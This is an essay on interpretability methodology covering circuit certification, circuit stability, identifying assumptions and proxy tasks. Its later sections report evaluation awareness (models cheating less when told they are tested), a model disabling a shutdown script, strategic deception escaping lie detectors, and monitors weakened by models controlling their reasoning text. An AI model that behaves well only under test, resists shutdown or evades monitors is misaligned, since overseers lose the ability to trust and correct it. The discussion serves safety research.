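| 2,000 prompts | 3.1% | 15% |

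Certificates supported these claims in 0.1% of tests, while the search's own scores supported 151 of the 855 claims (18%). Those scores came from the same 256 prompt pairs that the search had used to choose the heads. A search is more likely to pick sets that happen to do well on its sample, so its scores tend to be too high.

### Why some claims jump

The *size* of a circuit, as He and colleagues use the term, is the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold. Suppose the best pair of heads succeeds on 90.1% of prompt pairs and the best set of three on 98%. With a threshold of 90%, the size is two. If the pair's rate fell to 89.9%, the size would rise to three, although the network would hardly have changed.

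Such jumps can occur whenever we select by one measure and report another. Here we select the sets of heads that pass and report the size of the smallest one. To certify that two heads suffice, we have to distinguish 90.1% from 90%, which takes at least 538,000 trials on average, even though the two possible answers differ by a whole head.

GPT-2 small is close to such a jump. Its best set of three heads succeeds on 90.5% of prompt pairs, and certifying that three heads suffice took a median of about 94,000 trials. In another model with the same architecture, the best pair of heads succeeds on 96.3%, and certifying that two suffice took a median of 528 trials.

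Integrated information (φ) jumps for the same reason, since it is the total damage done by whichever cut does the least damage per connection. When a cut through three connections ties with a cut through ten on damage per connection, the second does 10/3 times as much total damage. In one family of networks, φ is about 0.27 bits on one side of such a tie and 0.89 on the other. He and colleagues certified that φ is above 0.5 bits at seven points on the high side. φ exceeded 0.5 by at least 0.389 bits at every point, but the median number of trials rose from 24,000 to 176 million as they moved 64 times closer to the tie.

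At an exact tie, a claim can be true and identified but impossible to certify. In the earlier network of four units, φ is 1.13 bits when all the units are equally reliable and drops to 0.33 bits if one is even slightly less reliable. Unless we already know that the units are equally reliable, we can't certify that φ is above 0.5 bits, because networks with φ below 0.5 predict almost exactly the same data.

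We can still certify a lower limit that holds on both sides of the jump. With 65,536 trials per dataset, He and colleagues certified that φ was above 0.31 in all 256 datasets from the tied network, and in all 256 from a network with one slightly less reliable unit. The same approach works for the pair of heads at 90.1%. Certifying that two heads suffice takes many trials, but the claim that no more than three are needed is true whichever side of the threshold the pair is on. With the set of three at 98%, the minimum for that claim is only about 60 trials.

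### Ten training runs

Training often moves networks across these jumps. He and colleagues compared ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seeds. With a threshold of 90%, they found these circuit sizes for indirect object identification:

| Heads in the smallest set found | Number of runs | Model's accuracy | Success rate of best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 98–99% | 98–99% |
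| 2 | 4 | 96–99% | 61–89% |
| 3 | 3 | 91–99% | 24–75% |
| 5 | 1 | 97% | 29% |

The minimum sizes of one to three heads are exact for the 1,000 prompt pairs used, because the researchers ruled out every smaller set. The five-head set is only the smallest that a search found. No pair of heads works in that run, so the smallest working set has between three and five heads.

The table shows that we can't assume a circuit size found in one network holds for another trained in the same way. It does not show that any one network has several circuits, because the ten results come from ten different networks. The size can also change within a run. In the run with five heads, the smallest set found changed size 12 times between step 20,000 and the end of training at step 143,000, going from one head to five, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

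Across ten runs and four tasks, He and colleagues tested 1,199 true claims that a given number of heads sufficed. In simulated audits, a typical claim needed 2.3 times the theoretical minimum number of trials. The 1% of claims requiring the most trials accounted for 54% of the sum of those minimums. Claims with small gaps therefore take up the most trials in a study of many networks. Because the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, allowing four times as many trials would at best halve the share of claims left unsettled.

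### Some circuit suffices, or no smaller one does

"The circuit has three heads" combines the claim that some set of three heads passes the test with the claim that no smaller set does.

The first needs only one example. The nearest network in which it is false is one where every passing set has fallen to the threshold, so trials on the best set alone can provide all the evidence. The second is false if even one smaller set passes, so we need evidence against each of them, and the costs add up. Suppose there are only four smaller sets:

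| Success rate of the set | Minimum average trials to show it is below 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 32 |
| 0.60 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| All four | 48 |

Most sets in a real model never succeed, and two failures are enough to rule out such a set, because a set with a true success rate of 90% or more would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. But a model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs of heads, so ruling them all out takes at least 112,560 trials.

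We don't need a stricter standard even though there are so many pairs. If the claim that no pair passes is false, then some particular pair does pass. To assert the claim, we would have to wrongly rule out that pair, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

When we look for one set that passes, testing more sets does raise the chance that one passes by luck. He et al. correct for this by giving the sets that a search proposes weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. If the third set alone provides the evidence, its bets must reach 240 coins instead of 20. The number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of this target, so the third set needs less than twice as many trials as it would without the correction. Trials count towards a set's certificate only if they are run after the search proposes that set, so the search can use any method.

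He and colleagues tried this on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. Each claim stated that some number of heads suffices. After a search and a pilot study, they registered each claim and its predicted cost, then tested the claim on fresh prompts.

They certified 220 of 223 claims, with between 32 and 45,329 trials each. The number of trials was within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims, and every certified set also exceeded its threshold on a separate sample. The proportion certified is high partly because they registered only claims that the pilot supported. The three claims they failed to certify all had a threshold of 98% in the smallest model, where the most-tested sets succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time. Certifying a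 set with a true rate of 98.05% takes at least about 470,000 trials, and the limit was 200,000.

They also certified 118 claims that no smaller set suffices. Here are five of the results for a threshold of 90%:

| Model and task | Heads needed | Trials for the upper limit | Trials for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, capitals | 3 | 100 | 114,948 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, capitals | 2 | 132 | 800 |
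| Qwen2.5 3B, capitals | 3 | 100 | 332,608 |
| SmolLM2 360M, capitals | 3 to 5 | 14,093 | 231,904 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, indirect objects | 2 to 7 | 777 | 1,568 |

The upper limit for SmolLM2 took many experiments to establish because its certified set succeeded only 90.7% of the time. The lower limit for the 7B model took few experiments but is weak, because the researchers tested single heads and not the model's roughly 307,000 pairs of heads. Each certificate has a 5% chance of error, so a claim that the exact size is three, which needs three certificates, could be wrong up to 15% of the time.

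The same approach also worked for claims about how five of the models refuse harmful requests.

### A certified circuit need not be the only one

A certificate that three heads suffice is valid even if many other sets of three also work. In the earlier model, where any two of three heads are enough, we could certify heads 1 and 2 without ever learning that heads 1 and 3 also work. He et al. give a real example from a small recurrent network with six hidden units. Three different sets of at most three units passed a 90% threshold, with success rates of 94.0%, 93.2% and 90.2%. Any one of these sets is enough to show that a circuit of at most three units can pass the threshold.

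To show that a set of heads is the only sufficient one of its size, we would have to rule out all the others. He and colleagues did this for pairs by testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in each of five models with GPT-2 small's architecture. In each model, exactly one pair of heads exceeded 90% on the 2,048 prompt pairs tested. But each model also has a set of three heads that passes, so that pair is not the only sufficient set.

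A certified set may also leave out much of the mechanism. The three heads that suffice in GPT-2 small are all what Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads, which steer the name mover heads away from the repeated name. The set includes none of the name movers, which copy the answer, and swapping the S-inhibition heads changes the answer because the name movers still run normally. The certified heads are therefore a place where one can switch the answer, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted a circuit that could do the task with everything else ablated. These are different questions, and running more trials on one would not answer the other.

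### How much circuits vary between samples

Most automated searches score each edge by its average effect on the answer and keep the highest-scoring edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this as an ordinary estimation problem. The researcher uses a sample of prompts to estimate an edge's average effect over all prompts of a given kind.

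They first measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 small by patching one edge at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. They then used *edge attribution patching*, a faster method that estimates every edge's effect at once from gradients, and the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Selecting the top edges can turn small errors in the scores into large differences between circuits. If a search keeps the 100 highest-scoring edges and many edges have similar scores near the cut-off, changing a few prompts can change which edges it keeps. Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 samples drawn with replacement from the same data. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits was 0.561. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this figure is above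 0.8.

Many of these circuits were also inaccurate. On average, they disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts. For indirect object identification in one version of Llama, different settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that common search settings work poorly than that accurate circuits are unstable.

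Méloux and colleagues add that instability does not prove a lack of identification, since some of it may come from sampling error that more prompts would remove.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that some of the instability comes from the scoring formula. The usual method changes one prompt into another in small steps, averages an edge's gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in the edge's activation. Suppose the gradient is 10 in the first step and 2 in the second, and the activation changes by 0 and then by 1. The usual score is 6 × 1 = 6. Multiplying each step's gradient by that step's change in activation gives 10 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, which is a better score because the activation changed only when the gradient was 2. When Wu and colleagues scored edges this way, circuits from different samples overlapped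 at least as much as with the usual method, and often more.

Better scoring did not remove the differences between phrasings. In a subject-verb agreement task, the sentence templates fell into two groups in GPT-2 small. Circuits for single sentences overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. Training models to have few nonzero weights did not solve the problem, because their circuits overlapped more across different tasks as well as across templates.

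Méloux and colleagues found a much higher overlap, 0.799, when they paraphrased prompts. But they averaged scores over whole datasets, which may have hidden differences between individual phrasings, and they did not paraphrase the verb task. In any case, a certificate covers only the prompts from which the researcher drew the trials, so one based on 12 templates may not hold for a thirteenth.

Some apparent variation comes from how researchers measure faithfulness. Wu and colleagues examine a common measure of error, |1 − c/m|, where m is the change in the full model's output between two prompts and c is the change in the circuit's. If m is 0.01 and c is 0.05, the error is 4. If m is 0.8 and c is 0.6, the error is 0.25, even though the difference between m and c is larger (0.2 rather than 0.04). For one real sentence, the error reached about 80. Wu and colleagues found that such extreme values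 usually occur when m is close to zero, so a very large error doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit has failed badly.

The stability guarantees in *Certified Circuits* cover limited changes to the dataset that a search uses, not whether the circuit it finds works.

### Hypothesis tests and random controls

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents tests of whether a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it is free of unnecessary parts. The team applied them to six published circuits. Circuits built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

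Such tests treat the circuit as fixed, so if a researcher chose the circuit using the same prompts, the results will tend to be too favourable, as the search scores for Pythia were.

A precise result can also be meaningless if an untrained network would produce it too. Méloux and colleagues warn of "dead salmon" artefacts, named after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish. The equivalent control in interpretability is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear alignment maps and the description scores for autoencoder features both failed this control. Testing them on more prompts would have made the misleading scores more precise without revealing the problem.

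The head-swapping test is less vulnerable to this problem because it has no trained map that could learn the task. Swapping every head at the last token gives the same output as running the donor prompt, so in a network that can't do the task, it would produce the right name only about half the time. A smaller set of heads could do better by chance on a particular batch of prompts, but a certificate limits how often that would mislead us.

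## Must a paper state its identifying assumptions, or is a useful explanation enough?

Certificates limit the risk of being misled by a small sample, but the meaning of a result still depends on assumptions, for example that a patch changed only the variable of interest. Readers can question those assumptions only if they know about them. In 2026, two research groups surveyed how interpretability papers present their claims.

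### What two surveys found

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten prominent papers, including Wang and colleagues' on indirect object identification. None had a section devoted to identifying assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Eight relied at least partly on what Lin and Liu call *validation metric substitution*, which is supporting a causal claim with a good score, such as high faithfulness, without stating the assumptions that connect the score to the claim. The other two, including Makelov and colleagues' paper on subspace patching, were about how such scores can mislead.

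Lin and Liu don't present their results as an estimate of how common the problem is, because they chose the ten papers deliberately and one person coded them all. They then had two people code 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But these coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text has such a section, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed.

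The two coders agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an identifying argument, depending on how they settled the disagreements. They argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, because coders would easily recognise a clear statement of assumptions. It could equally mean that the categories were vague or that abstracts were too short to judge.

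Joshi and colleagues instead surveyed the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers. They assigned each claim two levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy, one for what the method could establish and one for what the wording implied. For example, if a paper used a classifier to predict a property from activations and concluded that the model "encodes" the property, they scored the evidence as associational and the wording as counterfactual. The wording was at a higher level than the evidence in 99 of the 185 claims they could score (53.5%). The rate averaged 64% in circuit discovery papers and 35% in applied papers.

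Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the original annotations with some human oversight. Seven language models then repeated the scoring, but their agreement on the level of the wording fell short of the standard Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. When Opus 4.5 scored the claims again with a fixed prompt, the rate was 41.9%. Reclassifying phrases that may be mere convention, such as "the circuit", lowered the original rate to 47%. The scoring also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

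The scoring rules even conflict with the checklist that Joshi and colleagues recommend, which lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Most of the gaps were only one level wide, typically a patching result described as "the circuit". But Joshi and colleagues explain elsewhere that calling a circuit "the mechanism" is not a mismatch of levels, because the experiment is of the right kind but doesn't rule out other circuits. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers often imply uniqueness than that they run the wrong kind of experiment. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to treat the figure as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

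### A norm from econometrics

Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt a convention from econometrics. Economists who claim that a treatment affects an outcome are expected to say early in the paper what allows them to infer this. Those who compare *potential outcomes*, meaning what would happen to each person with and without the treatment, usually assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. They also often assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Researchers who use causal graphs have to state the graph.

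According to Lin and Liu, this convention did not end disputes about identification in economics, but it gave critics something specific to dispute. Someone who doubts an estimate of demand based on rainfall, for example, can ask whether rain also keeps shoppers at home. Lin and Liu's version for interpretability has five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
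2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it.
3. List the identifying assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the main assumptions fail.

None of these requires authors to state the estimand, which is the first item on Joshi and colleagues' checklist. The omission is serious because zero ablation and mean ablation can give different but equally correct answers about the same attention head. The slope of demand is well defined even when no available data identify it, so Lin and Liu go too far when they write that a causal claim has no meaning without the conditions that identify it.

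Lin and Liu expect the objection that a required section on assumptions would fill up with boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions with substantive tests. They answer a second objection, that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, by saying that the norm covers only papers that use causal language and that other authors can describe their results without it. This leaves a loophole, since an author could delete the word "causes" and still give readers the same impression.

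### A worked example from a system card

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with a system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests. According to the card, in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice.

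cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge gave it a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 meant that the evidence was weak or that the awareness had no connection to anything the model did. Scores of 6 or more meant that readouts of the model's internal state connected the awareness to a particular choice. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

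To say that awareness "shaped" a choice is to make a causal claim. Here is one way to apply the norm to it, with an estimand added:

- *Estimand.* Let r1 be the rate of harmful choices in the audit, and r0 what the rate would be if the model did not represent the situation as a test. The estimand is r0 − r1. A rate is easier to define than a count of altered transcripts, because the model picks its words at random and might have chosen differently anyway.
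- *Intervention.* Find a direction in the activations that separates tests from ordinary use, subtract it while the model runs, and repeat the audit.
- *Assumption 1.* The direction carries the recognition of a test and nothing else that affects the choice, such as general caution.
- *Assumption 2.* Subtracting it removes all of that recognition.
- *Assumption 3.* The model otherwise works normally after the subtraction.
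- *Stress test.* Subtract unrelated directions of the same length. If harmful choices rise just as much, the increase does not come specifically from removing awareness.

The experiment will probably overstate the effect of awareness if assumption 1 fails because the direction also carries caution, and will probably understate it if assumption 2 fails. If both assumptions are in doubt, the measured effect is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound.

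The experiment is feasible. The system card for Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, has a section on inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes a similar intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it misbehaved about 8% of the time after researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness. Nanda and colleagues say that the intervention only partly solved the problem, which suggests that assumption 2 did not fully hold.

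Without such an experiment, the 43% figure is compatible with a wide range of values for r0. Suppose the model makes harmful choices in 2% of all transcripts, and half of these are among the 43% that the judge flagged. Even if we assume awareness made no difference in the other 57%, r0 could be anywhere from 1% to 44%. Also assuming that awareness never makes the model behave worse raises the lower limit only to 2%.

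We can also change awareness from outside the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards. In Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result suggests that r0 is higher than r1, but it is tentative and comes from a single environment. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave well, whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

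### The pragmatic case

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite the Sonnet 4.5 audit as an example of how interpretability should be done. Their team no longer aims to completely reverse-engineer networks. It now starts from a real goal, such as catching a model that deceives its developers, and looks for a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal. They recommend trying simple methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning.

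One argument for this approach is that researchers easily fool themselves when they measure progress by properties of the explanation. In 2024, the team improved how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations. But nobody knew how much accuracy was enough, or how a better score related to an autoencoder's usefulness. The team learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

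A list of identifying assumptions might not have revealed this. An author could have claimed that the dictionary recovers the model's true features, given plausible reasons, and still been wrong. The conditions in the uniqueness theorems for dictionaries are also very hard to check in a language model, whereas anyone can check whether a classifier works on new data.

Proxy tasks can also test understanding. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover it. A proxy task can also be a falsifiable prediction of a hypothesis. This makes the pragmatic view much less opposed to theory than it first appears. Nanda and colleagues say that ambitious reverse-engineering may still succeed and should not stop. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team argues only that significant impact doesn't require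 near-complete understanding.

### Several correct explanations

Some philosophers of science have a different reason to doubt that we need a unique explanation. *Explanatory pluralism* holds that the world is too complex for any single explanation to cover everything, so several can be correct together. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends on which concepts a person already has and what they want to do. Someone who wants to intervene crudely on a model needs less detail than someone who wants to guarantee its performance.

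Examples from neural networks support this view. Both descriptions of the small XOR network's hidden layer are exactly true. A researcher who reports the three heads that can switch GPT-2 small's answer does not contradict one who reports the larger circuit that can do the task alone.

But pluralism doesn't make all rival explanations compatible. Méloux and colleagues found many that conflict even though they serve the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way. If two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, at least one of them is wrong, whatever their purpose.

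*Evaluating Explanations* also takes a pluralist approach. It distinguishes properties that make an explanation more likely to be true from properties that researchers happen to value. An explanation can be useful for one purpose even if it has few properties of the first kind. Pluralism is therefore a good reason not to demand a single best description of a network. It is also a reason to state the estimand, because readers can't tell whether two explanations conflict until they know what question each one answers.

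### When does success on a proxy task carry over?

In reply to Nanda and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. They cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when people optimise for it, and recommend testing regularly for such failures.

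Suppose that a detector scores perfectly on a benchmark of honest answers and of lies that the model announces in its reasoning. Here are two explanations of its success:

| Case | Detector responds to an intention to deceive | Detector responds to words about lying |
|---|---|---|
| The model announces a lie | Alarm | Alarm |
| The model lies without announcing it | Alarm | No alarm |
| The model honestly discusses a character who lies | No alarm | Alarm |

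More announced lies would never distinguish these explanations, so Joshi and colleagues are right about this benchmark. Examples of the second case would distinguish them but are hard to collect, because we would need to know when a model is secretly lying. Examples of the third case would also distinguish them, and anyone can write those. Thinking about rival explanations can show us which easy test to add.

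The reply is too strong as a general rule. If the benchmark cases are a random sample of the cases the detector will be used on, its accuracy carries over whatever the mechanism, apart from sampling error. We need to consider rival explanations when the benchmark cases differ from those in use. Nanda and colleagues expect this to be usual because future models will be qualitatively unlike today's. Even then, success on many varied tasks can make a rival explanation improbable without ruling it out.

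We also don't need a unique explanation. Suppose ten explanations fit the benchmark and all predict that the detector will work on the next model. The prediction is then identified, at least relative to those ten, even though the mechanism isn't. The only explanations that could undermine the prediction are ones that also fit the benchmark but predict that the detector will fail.

Joshi and colleagues add that identifiability theory makes failures predictable, but there is little evidence for this so far. They described the poor performance of autoencoder classifiers on unfamiliar data as a failure of identification after other researchers had already observed it. They acknowledge that testing such predictions in advance remains future work. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments, autoencoders that gave more consistent features did not reliably do better in feature-removal tests. Joshi and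 colleagues identify a real gap in the pragmatic argument, but researchers have yet to show that identifiability theory fills it better than broader testing does.

### Debugging, monitoring and assurance

Debugging rarely requires a unique explanation. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

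This shows that the clearer prompt fixes the problem in that setting. The team concluded that the model had simply been confused, but it may instead have had some tendency to avoid shutdown that gave way only to an explicit order. Both explanations fit the result. Someone who only wants the script left alone doesn't have to choose between them, but the choice matters for predicting whether the model will accept shutdown when nobody has specified the priority.

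Debugging requires more precise identification when the repair edits a single fact, because the researcher has to know which direction corresponds to which fact, or at least check for side effects.

*Monitoring* is an intermediate case. A classifier that watches for harmful requests can use any of many equivalent directions, as long as it stays accurate. The main danger is that a change in the model or its users will break the classifier, so the company has to rule out explanations under which a likely change would make it fail, and keep testing it on new cases. Anthropic reports in the system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model is among the most capable it has tested at controlling what it writes in its extended reasoning. A monitor that relies on that text could become less reliable even if its past record were perfect.

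*Assurance that a behaviour is absent* has the strictest requirements. Finding one mechanism that produces honest answers doesn't show that the network lacks another that produces deceptive ones, and disabling one circuit for a behaviour may leave a backup that still produces it. The behaviour has to be absent under every explanation that fits the evidence. Those explanations can otherwise differ, so even here we don't need to identify a unique mechanism.

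In the same system card, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no instances of long-horizon strategic deception. The implications of this result depend on what the monitoring could have detected. Suppose a company checks a million randomly chosen conversations and finds no deception. If its monitor catches every case, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in a million. If the monitor catches half of all cases, the limit is about 6 in a million. The checks place no limit on any kind of deception that the monitor never catches.

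Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a broader claim of absence, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment in its models is very unlikely. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models, an analysis of the training process and the results of its alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. If so, good behaviour in tests could come from a model without harmful aims or from one that hides them when it recognises a test.

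Evidence from inside the network could help distinguish these two possibilities, but only if a harmful aim would show up in the readouts. Researchers can partly check this by planting goals in models and having investigators search for them. If the investigators find 19 of 20 planted goals, a search that finds nothing in a new model is fairly reassuring about goals of that kind. Applying the same detection rate to goals that arise in ordinary training requires assuming that they are no harder to find than planted ones.
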